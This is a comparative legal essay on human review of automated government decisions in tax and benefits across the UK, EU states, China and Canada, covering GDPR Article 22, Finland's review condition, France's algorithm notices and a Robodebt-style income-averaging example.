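British claimants had neither kind of protection, because the department had no deadline for reconsidering a decision. Michael Connor had received Employment and Support Allowance (ESA) since 2014. The department had found him ineligible in 2015, but a tribunal decided in his favour. On 18 October 2018, after a new assessment, the department again decided that he was fit to work, and his payments ended.

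He asked for a reconsideration twelve days later. Someone at the department entered his letter wrongly in the electronic document system, which classed it as "unstructured whitemail", the category for general post that staff still have to sort. The department did not decide his request until March 2019.

The delay also cost him money. Benefit decisions normally take effect at once, even if the claimant appeals. Under an exception for ESA, many claimants can keep receiving the benefit on their doctor's evidence until the tribunal decides. But this "payment pending appeal" starts only when there is an appeal, and regulation 3ZA prevented claimants from appealing until the department had reconsidered its decision. They received nothing under the exception while they waited.

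Connor represented himself and won. In July 2020 the High Court held that the requirement unjustifiably obstructed access to a court, which Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Unfit for work?* (2020). The ruling covers only ESA claimants who would qualify for payment pending appeal, according to Disability Rights UK's *High Court rules mandatory reconsideration requirement for ESA claimants unlawful*. These claimants can now appeal straight away. The department did not challenge the judgment and said it was putting it into practice, in an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*.

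This came too late for some claimants. CPAG's *ESA*, guidance from a child poverty charity, notes that many people had claimed universal credit while they waited and permanently lost their income-related ESA as a result.

The judgment suggests that a compulsory review is open to legal challenge if it has no time limit and also withholds money that the person would receive during an appeal. The court did not object to the department reviewing its decisions first, and mandatory reconsideration remains in place for other benefits. Other claimants who wait months without payment may find the judgment hard to use, because most benefits are not paid while an appeal is pending.

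### Other ways past the duty

The wording of regulation 3ZA creates a smaller exception, because the duty applies only if the written decision tells the claimant that she must apply for a revision before appealing. If the template for computer-generated letters omits this statement, the recipients should be able to appeal directly.

Elsewhere, people can often skip the review only if the authority agrees. A German taxpayer can sue at once, but the lawsuit goes ahead only if the authority consents. A Dutch objector can ask the authority to let the case go straight to court. An Austrian taxpayer can skip the authority's preliminary decision only if the complaint asks for this and the authority passes the complaint to the court within three months. Under the ruling in Findok, a request in a later letter does not count. These arrangements make sense when both sides know that the dispute is about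 a point of law that no reviewer will concede, but they help much less when the taxpayer wants to escape a slow office that prefers to keep the case.

Austria also omits the preliminary decision if the taxpayer argues only that a statute is unconstitutional or that a regulation or treaty is unlawful. This could cover someone who accepts that the program applied the rule correctly but objects to the rule itself. The Supreme Administrative Court read the exception narrowly in VwGH (2022), so the authority must still decide first if the taxpayer adds any other ground, for instance that the program used the wrong income.

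### What the court then reviews

An unsuccessful review leaves two decisions, and the court needs to know which one it is judging. French law has the simplest answer. Article L. 412-7 of the code on relations between the public and the administration now provides that the decision on a compulsory review replaces the first decision. The person therefore has to contest the second decision, and faults that belonged only to the first usually no longer matter.

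French tax claims do not fit this rule well, because the tax court can set the correct amount itself. It will not cancel a correct bill just because the tax authority gave poor reasons for rejecting the claim.

Under section 44 of Germany's Fiscal Court Code, the court reviews the original notice with any changes made by the decision on the objection. If the program demanded €3,000 and the reviewer reduced this to €1,000, the court considers a notice for €1,000. British benefit appeals work in much the same way. The claimant appeals against the department's decision as originally made or as revised, and under the Social Security Act the tribunal must ignore circumstances that arose after that decision.

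A Dutch court judges the authority's decision on the objection, which should follow a full reconsideration. De Bellis notes that the authority considers the facts and the law as they stand at the time of the review. This often makes little difference for a tax year that has already ended, but it can matter a great deal for a permit or a continuing benefit, because the person's circumstances may have changed since the automated decision. If the court finds the reasons inadequate, it can order a new decision on the objection or let the authority repair the reasoning while the appeal is pending.

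In Austria, a taxpayer has one month after the preliminary decision to ask for a decision by the court (JUSLINE, *§ 264 BAO*). If she does, the law treats her original complaint as undecided again. But the findings in the preliminary decision still count as points that the authority has put to her, according to VwGH (2022), so she needs to answer them. For example, if the official wrote that her bank records showed a second income, she cannot resubmit the old complaint without addressing that finding.

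In China, the outcome of the review also determines whom the person sues. If the higher authority upholds the first decision, both authorities become defendants. If it changes the decision, it is the only defendant. Under a revised regulation in force since 1 July 2026, the authority under review must explain in its written reply why its decision was appropriate as well as lawful, according to CTILS's *China Revises the Implementing Regulation of the Administrative Reconsideration Law* (2026). So even if a case starts with an unexplained computer result, the file should at least contain an explanation by the time the case reaches court.

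### Can a human review cure an unlawful automated decision?

Suppose the law did not allow a computer to decide Mrs Lupin's case alone. An official then reviews the case carefully and concludes that she does owe the tax. There is little direct authority on whether the review makes the demand lawful, and the answer probably depends on what was wrong with the first decision.

An authority can fairly easily add reasons missing from a decision. The Dutch contributors to Zußner and Wang see the objection as an opportunity to do so. German tax law lets the authority supply missing reasons even during the court case. It also bars annulment for a procedural fault alone if the authority could not have reached a different result. Since German officials have no discretion over the amount of tax owed, a correct bill might well survive a faulty procedure. De Bellis sees a wider change, in which authorities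 explain their decisions in stages and internal review becomes a normal place to do so.

The lack of human involvement is harder to repair, because the law may have required an official's judgement before the decision took effect. If the law lets a computer decide on condition that human review is guaranteed, the later review meets that condition and there may be nothing to repair. But if the law requires an official to consider the case first, a review months later comes after the authority has already demanded the money. The contributor on EU law argues that a court would quash a fully automated notice for lack of human intervention. The authority would then have to decide again, this time assessing the program's output and explaining it.

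Zußner and Wang report a comparable rule for Chinese penalties. Officials must check the evidence from electronic monitoring equipment, such as traffic cameras, before they use it to punish someone. By analogy, a tax official would have to verify any case the program flags as suspicious before imposing a penalty. Chinese reviewers can also declare a decision unlawful without cancelling it, for instance when a procedural fault was minor and did not affect the person's rights. It seems hard to call the lack of any human check minor when the penalty is for fraud.

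In a 2026 case, an Austrian court excused an error in the automated delivery of tax notices. After an audit, a tax office had approved a batch of new assessments, together with the notices that reopened the old ones, with a single keystroke. The delivery system sent the new assessments out hours before the reopening notices, although legally the reopening comes first. The Supreme Administrative Court held that this did not affect their validity, according to PwC's *Austrian Supreme Administrative Court VwGH's decision on Databox gate*. Because an official had approved everything and only the delivery went wrong, the ruling would be hard to apply to a notice that no official had approved.

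If review cured everything, authorities would also risk very little by breaking the law. For example, a program might unlawfully issue 10,000 notices, and 200 people might ask for a review. Officials would look at those 200 cases and confirm most of them. The other 9,800 notices would become final when the deadline passed, without ever receiving the human decision that the law required.

However, annulling a correct tax bill because a computer issued it may only lead to a second, identical bill. The most sensible compromise may be to treat a genuine full reconsideration as a new decision from its own date. The taxpayer would then owe the tax, but the authority would have no basis for surcharges or seizures made before an official had considered the case. The French replacement rule could develop this way, but the German rule would be harder to adapt because it keeps the original notice in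 effect.

### Ending up worse off

A reviewer who reconsiders the whole decision may also find mistakes in the person's favour. German tax law allows the authority to increase the bill during the objection procedure, but the authority must first warn the taxpayer and let her respond. She can then withdraw the objection, which normally leaves the original bill in place. Austrian tax law also has no general ban on a worse result for the taxpayer. British benefit law allows the department to revise any decision under review, and a claimant who asks for a higher award can lose her existing award.

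In Sweden, an agency may not change a decision to the disadvantage of a person who has asked for reconsideration. China has a similar rule, but it does not apply if a third party has asked for the opposite result. In the Netherlands, an objection should not normally leave the objector worse off, although the authority can still use any separate power it has to correct the decision. Under French tax law, the authority can set other underpayments it finds against a reduction, but only up to the amount of tax in dispute, so the claim may fail without increasing the bill.

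The risk may be greater after an automated decision, because a taxpayer who complains about one wrong figure prompts a human to read the other figures for the first time. In Germany she will at least get a warning before the bill goes up, whereas a British benefit claimant has to consider the risk before she sends the request.

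## Where authorities may automate only if a human will review

In the European Union, an authority that wants to decide people's cases entirely by computer must comply with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Several countries make automation conditional on human review because of this article, although, as worded, it gives people dealing with public authorities less protection than is often assumed.

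### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her. A tax bill or the refusal of a benefit easily meets this test. Although the article describes a right, the Court of Justice of the European Union reads it as a ban that applies even if the person never invokes it.

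Three exceptions allow a computer to decide alone: if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if she has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable measures to protect her rights. Public authorities mostly need the third. A taxpayer has no contract with the tax office, for example, and consent means little when the authority controls the benefit.

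When a decision is based on a contract or consent, the article gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention from the controller (the body responsible for the data), the right to give her view and the right to contest the decision. The article does not list these rights for decisions that national law authorises. The preamble, which is not binding, says human intervention should be available in every case. The Court of Justice relied on the preamble in its 2023 judgment on German credit scores and held that national legislation must provide at least the same three rights.

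A legislature can choose how to provide the safeguards that Article 22 requires. Internal review is convenient because the authority already has staff who can change a decision. But Article 22 does not specify how thoroughly the human reviewer must examine the case, or whether the reviewer may be the staff member who wrote the program's rules. It also protects only natural persons, so a company that receives an automated penalty must rely on other law for protection.

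### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital legislation. Its draft would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement of when such decisions are allowed. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission was moving away from a general ban. The three existing exceptions would have become the three permitted cases, so the legal difference may be smaller than it sounds. But courts tend to read exceptions narrowly, and they might read a list of permissions more broadly.

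The Commission also wanted to loosen the contract exception so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, feared that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention could become a formality.

The first change met resistance in the Council of the EU, where the member states negotiate. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text appeared to drop the new structure of Article 22. The Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) is a later version, dated 21 May. Its preamble again describes a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, but the text keeps the looser contract exception.

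The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament can start only once Parliament has its own position, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. That may take a while because its members have proposed many changes. The privacy organisation noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and electronic privacy for its *Ranking* (2026).

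Until the two sides agree, Article 22 applies as it stands. A looser contract exception would matter much more to banks and employers than to tax offices and benefit agencies, which act under legislation.

### Finland makes review a condition

Finland has one of the clearest links between automation and review. Act 487/2023 (*Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta*, Suomen säädöskokoelma, 2023) added a chapter on automated decisions to the Administrative Procedure Act from 1 May 2023. An authority must meet several conditions before it may automate a decision.

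The authority must first decide whether the case needs individual judgement. Section 53e allows automation if no such judgement is needed, for instance if a payment depends only on age and registered income. It also allows automation if an official has already assessed the part that needs judgement. For example, an official might decide that a medical certificate proves incapacity for work, and the computer then calculates the benefit and issues the decision. This is still an automated decision because nobody checks the final amount.

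The computer must then apply what the Act calls processing rules. Parliament defined these in the same package (*Eduskunnan vastaus EV 303/2022 vp*) as rules that a natural person has written in advance. This definition seems to exclude a learned model from making the decision. It does not obviously stop an authority from using such a model to choose which cases an official should examine, since choosing a case does not close it.

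Section 53f adds the guarantee of review. The person who receives the decision must be able to request rectification of any part of it, free of charge. The authority that made the decision, or another authority under the same data controller, must handle the request. As a rule, that authority may not automate its decision on the request.

The guarantee does not apply if the computer grants what the person asked for and the claim concerns no other party. Someone who applies for €500 and receives €500 has nothing to contest. The authority must offer a review if she receives only €300, or if granting her claim affects someone else, such as another parent claiming the same allowance. The exception covers many decisions, including most of those that Finnish Customs automates.

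Section 53f refers to the review procedure in another chapter of the Administrative Procedure Act, or to an equivalent procedure, and does not seem to create a right to review by itself. An authority therefore cannot automate refusals in a field where no legislation provides a suitable review. A legislature that wants the savings from automation has to provide the review first.

The authority must also adopt and publish a formal decision to start using the system. For at least five years it must be able to show which rules decided each case and where a person took part. This should help a reviewer identify which version of the program produced a refusal made two years earlier.

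Many authorities had automated their work before these rules became law. Parliament let existing systems continue for 18 months, until November 2024, even without guaranteed review. During that time, two people with identical refusals could have different rights depending on when the authority had installed its software.

### Why the Finnish parliament relied on review

The main reason was the GDPR, which lets national law authorise automated decisions only if that law also provides suitable protection. Section 53f closely follows the protection in Article 22. A human decides the request, and the review stays with the same data controller because the GDPR requires intervention from the controller. The person can contest every part of the decision and use the request to state her view. The existing right to appeal to a court was not enough because a judge, though human, does not belong to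 the authority that holds the data.

Review also suited Finland because the general procedure already existed and many offices had staff who handled such requests. Parliament could therefore make review a condition of automation without creating a new institution.

The condition now also applies outside the GDPR's scope. In the same package, Finland's parliament let authorities that process data for criminal justice and national security automate administrative cases under the same chapter. Separate data-protection rules govern those authorities, but people dealing with them get the same guarantee of human review.

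In an opinion to parliament in November 2022 (Hallinto-oikeus, *Asiantuntijalausunto*), the Helsinki Administrative Court supported the bill in general but criticised section 53f. The court thought data protection had influenced the drafting too much. It argued that automated decision-making is mainly about deciding administrative cases, and that a program's mistakes can harm companies as well as people. The Finnish constitution does not distinguish between companies and people when it guarantees proper handling of a case.

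The court also expected automated decisions to lack the detailed reasons and clear list of underlying documents that it needs. It therefore wanted a review before every appeal to the court and suggested extending the guarantee to everyone entitled to appeal, but parliament kept the reference to natural persons.

The argument about companies is hard to answer, because a small firm with a wrong customs bill may be no better at dealing with software than its owner would be. Other legislation may give the firm a right to review, but section 53f does not make automation depend on it. The court's second wish is more debatable because it would change the purpose of the guarantee. Parliament wanted to give people access to a human, whereas the court wanted to require them to go through human review before they could go to a judge. The two aims are compatible if the review is quick, but a slow compulsory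 review can leave people without money for months, as it did in the Connor case.

### France and the computer's power to assess

France's data protection act of 1978 originally banned fully automated administrative decisions. In 2018 the government argued that people did not always need human intervention to protect their rights, and parliament created a wide exception for administrative decisions. The French edition of the Defender of Rights' report, *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (2024), recounts this history.

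Some senators wanted to allow less automation. The Senate's law committee adopted Joissains (2018), *Amendement N° COM-60*, which would have limited computers to applying legal rules strictly to facts that someone had established and classified by other means. Joissains, the committee's rapporteur, feared that a program would miss unusual circumstances, that nobody would know what criteria a self-learning program used, and that authorities would hide new rules inside software. She gave the example of Admission post-bac, the forerunner of Parcoursup, which ranked applicants to university courses by criteria that no regulation had set out.

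The final law did not adopt this limit, which resembles the one Finland chose five years later. But article 47 of the data protection act says that an authority may not decide an administrative appeal solely by automated processing, a rule taken almost word for word from the amendment.

Opponents in the Senate took the law to the Constitutional Council, arguing that officials would give up their power to assess individual situations. In *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018*, the Council accepted that a computer could carry out this assessment if it used rules and criteria the authority had defined in advance. It listed three conditions for relying on an algorithm alone.

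The first condition is that the authority tells the person about the algorithm and explains its main features on request. If explaining them would reveal a protected secret, the authority cannot use the algorithm as the sole basis for a decision. The second is that the person can bring an administrative appeal, which the authority must decide without relying exclusively on the algorithm. The third is that the algorithm does not use sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin or political opinions.

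The ban on sensitive data may limit automation more than the other two conditions. An authority can hardly assess a disability benefit claim without health data, so a computer cannot decide such a claim alone. The Defender of Rights notes that European judges have recently read the category broadly to include data that reveal sensitive information only indirectly. If French courts follow them, authorities may have to return some decisions to officials.

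The word "exclusively" in the rule on appeals leaves room for a reviewer to run the program again and give its result some weight. She must contribute something of her own, but neither article 47 nor the Council specifies how much. The rule's requirements are also unclear when the authority never answers and the law treats its silence as a refusal.

The Council also ruled out relying solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's oversight. A model that developers train once and then leave unchanged is not literally covered by this ban, but it would still have to meet the Council's other requirements. The authority must have defined the rules and criteria in advance, and must be able to explain in detail, and in an understandable form, how it treated the person. A small decision tree might meet these requirements, but it is difficult to see how a large neural network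 could.

### Limits that apply before the decision

Other countries pay more attention to which cases a computer may decide. In Germany, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. A margin of assessment is the freedom courts leave an authority in applying a vague term, such as suitability for a post. Ferrari Zumbini observes that German law is cautious about technology, and that the constitution of Bremen declares that human beings stand above machines. Yet she names slow digitisation, rather than the law, as the main obstacle to automation.

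A separate rule for tax, section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code, lets a tax office issue an assessment by computer unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. One such reason is that the taxpayer has written something in the free-text field of the tax return. A taxpayer can therefore have an official look at her case before the assessment is issued, without having to contest anything. This helps someone who knows that her case is unusual, but not someone whose assessment is wrong because an employer reported the wrong salary, since she had no reason to write anything.

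Under the general procedure act, an authority that uses automated equipment must also consider relevant information the person provides that the system would not pick up. Ferrari Zumbini connects this duty with the right to a hearing in section 28, but that section lets authorities skip the hearing when they issue decisions with automated equipment. The written information may therefore be all that an official sees.

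Neither section 35a nor section 155(4) makes automation conditional on a later review, but the German objection procedure usually provides one. Where a state has abolished objections in a field, the person has to go straight to court, and a court is not the controller. A state that wanted to automate refusals in such a field would probably have to create another way to reach a human to satisfy the Court of Justice.

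Schleswig-Holstein's 2022 act on data-driven information technology in public administration lets people object to a decision because an AI system made it, and have a human check it. They don't have to find a mistake first, which is valuable because outsiders can rarely identify a learned model's mistakes.

In Austria, the main issue is who is responsible for the decision. The general procedure act requires an authorised person to approve written decisions. According to Ferrari Zumbini, the Constitutional Court has accepted automated decisions if a specific law attributes them to the competent authority and waives the signature. She adds that the person must be able to intervene and replace the computer's result with a human assessment. Tax law simply treats automated notices as approved.

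Spain likewise requires the administration to name the body responsible for an automated decision if someone challenges it. People therefore know where to send a complaint, but they have no guarantee that a human will make a fresh decision. One region, Aragon, bans automated decisions that depend on subjective criteria.

### Italy's non-exclusivity principle

Italian judges developed their own rule before parliament legislated. In ruling 2270/2019, the Council of State, the highest administrative court, considered an algorithm that had assigned teachers to posts, sending some far from home and against their preferences. The court accepted that the ministry could use an algorithm but insisted that people and judges be able to understand the rule it applied.

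Later that year, in ruling 8472/2019, the court set out the principle of non-exclusivity, which it drew from Article 22. The decision-making process must include a person who can check, confirm or reject the computer's result. The principle leaves open when that person must act. It could require an official to examine every result before the authority sends it, or only those that people contest. The first reading would rule out automated decisions altogether, while the second would come close to the Finnish and French rules.

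Law 132 of 2025, Italy's statute on artificial intelligence, is closer to the first reading. Under article 14, public bodies may use AI only to support their work, and a person keeps the power to decide and sole responsibility for the decision. But the statute covers only AI, which it defines, as EU law does, as systems that infer how to produce outputs. A program that applies fixed rules probably falls outside article 14, although it may produce far more refusals than any machine-learning model.

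Article 14 also gives the person no new procedure. It sets no time limit and does not specify who will review her case. Italian law is stricter than most in requiring a responsible human, but someone who doubts that the human really considered her case still has to use the ordinary remedies.

### Britain, Canada and Sweden

Britain is still waiting for an administrative law on automated decisions, as Ferrari Zumbini writes, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed its data-protection rules. The Act replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR and drops the general ban on letting a computer make significant decisions. An authority may now do so if it tells people about the decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data.

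This gives benefit claimants the promise of human review that British social security law lacks. Many disability claims contain health data, so they fall under the stricter conditions. However, the 2025 Act does not explain how human intervention relates to mandatory reconsideration. One careful review could presumably serve both purposes. Otherwise a claimant might obtain human intervention, lose, and still have to ask for a reconsideration before she can go to the tribunal.

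Canada's federal government regulates its automated decisions through a policy, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, rather than a statute. A department must first assess a system's likely impact and place it on one of four levels. At the two lower levels, where the effects are modest and reversible, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At the two higher levels, a human must make the final decision, whether or not the person affected asks for human involvement.

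The department must tell people who want to contest a result what remedies exist, but the directive does not create a new right to review. A person subject to a low-impact decision may therefore have only the remedies that other laws provide. The department itself assesses which decisions are low-impact, and it may consider a small overpayment notice minor even when the notice causes someone to miss a rent payment.

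Sweden attaches no special condition to automation. Section 28 of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2018, provides that one official, several officials together or an automated process can make a decision. The section doesn't limit the kind of case or software. The legislature relied on the general rules, under which an authority must correct an obviously wrong decision if it can do so quickly and without harming a party. Social insurance has its own, more demanding reconsideration procedure.

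An advantage of this approach is that people keep the same rights however the authority made the decision. But the general rules do not guarantee that a human will deal with the request, so it is doubtful whether section 28 alone satisfies Article 22 as the Court of Justice now reads it. The question may take time to settle, because courts play little part in controlling digital administration in the region. A 2024 report for the Nordic Council of Ministers found that ombudsmen take the lead instead.

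### Decisions that an official signs

Most of these rules apply only when a computer has decided alone. They deal much less with partly automated decisions, which are often just as important to the person affected. The table compares how far each rule covers decisions that an official signs after seeing a computer's calculation or score.

| Rule | Does it cover the official's decision? |
|---|---|
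| Article 22 GDPR | Only if the official's part is empty, or if an earlier automated score plays a determining role |
| Finland, section 53f | No, if the official checks and approves the decision |
| France, article 47 | The conditions for automation do not apply, but a computer still may not decide an appeal alone |
| Germany, section 35a | No; the original 1976 act already allowed decisions with the help of automated equipment |
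| Italy, non-exclusivity | The official may supply the required human contribution, but the person gains no special review |
| Britain, 2025 Act | Only if human involvement is not meaningful |
| Canada, directive | Yes, including systems that only assess or recommend |
| Sweden, section 28 | No special protection for either kind of decision |

These rules can give authorities an incentive to keep an official in the process for appearance's sake. Suppose a computer recommends refusing 300 claims in a day and an official confirms every refusal. The guarantee of human review should apply if she only clicked to confirm, but the claimants would have to prove this, and they cannot see how long she spent on each file. An authority that openly automated the same refusals would have to offer human review from the start.

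People may not know that a decision was automated, and someone who believes an official considered her case has no reason to ask for human review. The Defender of Rights receives few complaints about algorithms and thinks this is because people contest the result, not the process behind it.

The missing guarantee matters less where ordinary internal review is available and officials carry it out. A French claimant can still bring an administrative appeal against a partly automated decision, and article 47 prevents a computer from deciding that appeal alone. Finland bans automated review however the authority made the first decision. In both countries, the reviewer should therefore be human even if the guarantee does not apply. The gap is more serious where no internal review exists, or where the reviewer receives little more than the same score.

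The credit-score judgment could close part of this gap if it also applies to public authorities' risk scores. An agency would then need a legal basis and safeguards for any score that largely decides whose benefit it stops. But this approach works best when one step clearly determines the outcome. Often the official gives the score some weight, perhaps more when she is busy, and neither she nor the claimant could say afterwards whether it was decisive.

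Canada avoids much of this argument by looking first at how much harm a decision can do. Departments must assess systems that only recommend decisions as well as those that make them. The Canadian rules are weaker in other respects, since they are government policy and add no right to review. But a legislature could combine the two approaches by guaranteeing human review of any seriously harmful decision in which a computer played a substantial part. An authority could not then avoid review by having an employee simply approve the computer's output.

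## Telling people that a computer decided, and why

A person can ask for a review only once there is a decision, and an online form can leave her unsure whether there has been one. Conticelli, in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, compares how legal systems would treat an invented restaurant owner, Mrs Ratatouille, who applies on a government platform for a bonus to offset losses from the COVID pandemic. After she fills in the form, a page appears stating that she is not eligible. It gives no reasons, and she cannot correct, withdraw or resubmit her application. When she contacts the office responsible, staff tell her that the page was a formal refusal. She never learns whether her business falls outside the scheme or she mistyped a figure.

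### When a "not eligible" screen counts as a decision

In a similar case, an applicant for COVID support was refused through a digital form and filed an objection, but the authority did not accept that the form's response was a decision. The District Court of Amsterdam held that it was, which made internal review and an appeal possible.

Most legal systems let courts review only a final decision, as the US Administrative Procedure Act does in section 704. An authority could therefore avoid review if its refusals did not count as decisions. In Austria, according to Conticelli, the message would count as a decision if it settled the applicant's rights, which seems the right test. Some online tools only estimate whether an application is likely to succeed, and someone discouraged by the estimate can still apply and receive a decision. Mrs Ratatouille cannot, because the platform has blocked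 her application and the office considers the matter closed. It would be unfair to treat the page as final when she wants to correct a figure but not when she wants to object.

If the page is a decision, the applicant can demand reasons for it in almost every system compared. British law has no general duty to give reasons, but fairness may require them. Conticelli expects a German court to find the refusal flawed because it gives no reasons. That is likely but not certain, since section 39 of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority omit reasons for decisions issued with automated equipment if the circumstances do not require them. A refusal that the applicant cannot understand would seem to require them.

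If she did mistype a figure, a chance to correct it before the platform closes the case would be most useful, and neither side would then need a review.

### Notice that a computer decided

Someone who has received a proper decision may still not know that a computer made it. In Finland, section 53g of the Administrative Procedure Act (Suomen säädöskokoelma, the statute book) requires the authority to state in the decision that it resolved the case automatically, and where to find its published decision to start using the system. If a case ends without a formal written decision, the authority must, by the time it closes the case, give the person this information in another way and tell her which data the outcome is based on. This would help someone in Mrs Ratatouille's position, because the duty does not depend on how lawyers classify the screen. However, an automated decision does not have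 to include the name of a person who can answer questions about it.

French law imposes a broader duty. Under article L. 311-3-1 of the code on relations between the public and the administration, a decision on one person's case must carry a notice if it rests on an algorithm, even if an official also took part. A decree by the French Premier ministre, *Décret no 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (2017), requires the notice to state the purpose of the algorithm, the right to ask for its rules and main features, and how to make the request. If the authority does not answer a request within a month, its silence counts as a refusal.

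French law expressly voids a decision for lacking a notice that an algorithm was used only if a computer alone made the decision. *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes* (Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) traces this gap to parliament. In 2016, senators made the notice compulsory against the government's wishes, because people who do not know about an algorithm cannot ask how it works. Two years later, the Senate's law committee wanted to void any decision that lacked the notice. The government accepted the penalty but put it in article 47 of the data protection act, which covers only fully automated decisions. Officials who rely on a computer's calculation must still mention it, but the law sets no express penalty if they don't.

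### What the reviewer has to reconstruct

Once someone asks for a review, the reviewer has to work out how the computer reached its result. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what decision records must preserve, judges a record by whether it makes review possible.

For an automated decision, the record should include the data that went into the program and the source of each item, since a wrong salary may come from the claimant, an employer or another agency's database. It should also identify the version of the rules that the program used, because programmers may have changed them since. The reviewer also needs the steps that led to the final figure. If the program compared a score with a threshold, the record should contain both numbers so that the reviewer can see how far apart they were.

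French law gives the person affected a right to much of the same information. Under article R. 311-3-1-2, which the 2017 decree added to the code, the authority must disclose on request, in an intelligible form:

- how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, and in what way
- the data it processed and their sources
- its parameters and any weights, as applied to the person's situation
- the operations it carried out

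*Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) points out that the authority must disclose all the parameters, not just the main ones, even if an official made the final decision. According to the Defender of Rights, companies also have a right to this disclosure. But the list of what must be disclosed does not mention the version of the rules, and the authority can withhold anything the law protects as secret.

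Software could produce much of this information automatically. The Dutch tax administration has a tool, ALEF, for building programs that carry out legal tasks such as tax calculations. *Human-centred explanation of rule-based decision-making systems in the legal domain* (2023) notes that such tools often cannot explain their results well, and proposes a method that answers questions and adapts the answers to the audience. A taxpayer might ask why her bill went up, while a reviewer might ask which article of the tax code a particular step is based on.

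### A debt created by averaging

An invented example shows why the steps matter. A woman earns 2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and then loses her job. For the next 13 fortnights she earns nothing and claims a benefit of 600 a fortnight. The rule reduces the benefit by half of any income above 150 in the same fortnight. She has no income while claiming, so she is entitled to the full 600.

Later, the agency receives her income for the whole year from the tax office: 26,000. Its program divides this by 26 and assumes that she earned 1,000 in every fortnight. It deducts half of 850, which is 425, and concludes that she should have received only 175. Over the 13 fortnights of her claim, this adds up to a debt:

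(1,000 − 150) ÷ 2 × 13 = 5,525

With the actual dates, her income during the claim is zero, so the deduction is zero and she owes nothing. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts against benefit claimants by averaging their income in this way.

The annual figure and the arithmetic are both correct. A reviewer who reruns the program will get 5,525 again. Some of the information on the French list would not help to find the error.

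| Information | In this case | Does it reveal the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the algorithm | It calculated the whole debt | No |
| Data and sources | 26,000 for the year, from the tax office | Only a hint, as an annual total has no dates |
| Parameters | First 150 ignored, then half deducted | No, both match the rule |
| Operations | 26,000 divided by 26, and 1,000 used for every fortnight | Yes |

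The reviewer can see from the record of operations that nobody ever reported an income of 1,000. To confirm the mistake, the reviewer needs payslips or the employer's record of when the job ended. If the file contains only the entry "income: 1,000", the reviewer cannot tell whether an employer supplied that figure or the program produced it.

The woman might well notice the problem before the reviewer does, since she knows when she was out of work, but she needs to see the 1,000 figure to do so. A letter that gives only the total debt and correctly explains the 150 threshold would look convincing and leave her with nothing to dispute.

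### Dutch rulings on calculations nobody can check

Dutch courts require authorities to disclose some of this information without waiting for a request. In May 2017 the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, ruled on permits for farms whose nitrogen emissions could damage protected nature areas. The authorities relied on AERIUS, a program that calculated how much nitrogen a farm would add and whether there was still room for it. The court called the program a "black box" for people who opposed a permit, because they could not check how the authority had reached its decision. So that opponents would not be at a disadvantage, the court required the responsible ministers to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the program in full, in good time and on their own initiative.

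The ministers had already put 190 factsheets online, but the court still found information missing. *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht* (Benhadi, 2019) lists some of the gaps. For example, the ministers had not provided the calculations behind the permit exemption for projects below a certain level of nitrogen, or explained how they arrived at the percentage of farms they expected to close. So an authority can publish a great deal and still leave out an assumption that the result depends on.

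The court had ruled similarly in 2015, in a case about a ring road in Groningen. The minister admitted at the hearing that an expert could not reproduce the noise calculations from the published maps and data. The minister argued that the missing coordinates were too bulky to attach and that opponents could have made an appointment to see them. The court held that the minister should have attached the data or provided them digitally. If neither was possible, the noise report should have indicated where people could inspect them.

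The court set out the limits of this duty in 2018, in a case about another road project. The Afdeling bestuursrechtspraak's *Digitalisering*, the court's own account of its case law, explains that an authority has to volunteer only the data it entered for the particular project, such as speed limits and congestion. People have to ask for standard data, such as habitat maps, and specify what they need if they can.

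In August 2018 the Dutch Supreme Court applied the reasoning of the AERIUS ruling to property valuations that authorities calculate with a model. An owner must be able to check the choices, data and assumptions and, if necessary, dispute them. The Supreme Court also held that year that the documents an authority must send to the court include digital files. But an objector who first sees the data in court has already gone through internal review without them.

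All these cases were about rule-based systems. The highest court for social security has been less demanding. In 2004 it found that a system for assessing incapacity for work was not transparent enough, but in 2019 it held that the agency did not have to hand over all the data or give a claimant access to the system. In a paper on Internetconsultatie.nl, the Dutch government has asked for public comments on whether the general administrative law act should include rules on algorithmic decisions.

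### Reasons that first appear in the review

In the Netherlands, the review decision must respond to the person's objections and give sound reasons, even if the first decision did not. In the averaging example, the reviewer could write that the program spread a year's income evenly, that the woman's payslips stop before her claim began, and that the debt is therefore zero. If she had worked for two fortnights during her claim, the reviewer could calculate the debt for those two alone.

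A reviewer may also come up with reasons that the program never used. *Record Sufficiency* explains that under American law, an agency may later elaborate on the reasons it gave for a decision but "may not provide new ones". The paper also cites the legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe, who distinguishes between how an authority made a decision and why. She warns that public bodies may offer justifications they thought of only afterwards.

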